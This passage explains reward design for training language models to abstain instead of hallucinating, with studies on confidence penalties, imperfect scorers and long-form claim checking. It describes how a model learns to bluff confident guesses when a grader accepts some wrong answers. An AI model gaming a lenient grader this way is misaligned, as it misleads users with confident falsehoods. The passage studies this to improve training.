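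Penalising confident errors more heavily seems worthwhile in practice. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied a model that answers from retrieved documents and found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. A reward based only on correctness treats these errors the same as low-confidence ones. *CalibraRL* also adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the question succeed, which should discourage needless abstention.

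### The scorer has to know the answer

All these rewards depend on someone being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a scorer accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $e$ of the wrong ones. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being accepted exceeds $t$, so the threshold for its actual chance of being right falls to

$$\frac{t - e}{1 - e}$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a scorer that misses half of the wrong answers lowers the confidence at which guessing beats abstaining from 75 to 50 percent. If it misses three-quarters of them, guessing is better whenever the answer has any chance of being right. Crowdworkers who rate a confident answer on its style could easily miss that many on an unfamiliar subject, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns that models used as graders sometimes accept bluffs too.

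The scorer can be wrong even about whether a problem has an answer. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn competition problems into unanswerable ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87 percent of the changes had worked. The rest would have been faulty training examples, including some problems that the model being trained could still have solved.

Long answers are even harder to score. Wang and colleagues had a 120-billion-parameter model check each claim against documents that the model being trained couldn't access, and gave the main reward only if every claim was supported. This training cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies from 16.6 to 5.2 and raised the share of correct claims from 28.7 to 52.2 percent. That is about nine fewer false claims and two fewer true ones per biography. An extra reward for making more claims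 lengthened the answers but made them less accurate.

The choice of scorer also mattered. In preliminary tests, a version of Google's Gemini Flash gave worse results than the stricter 120-billion-parameter model.

With reinforcement learning, the annotator therefore checks answers instead of writing them. Checking is often easier, especially when the annotator has a source to consult, but their knowledge still limits which answers they can check.
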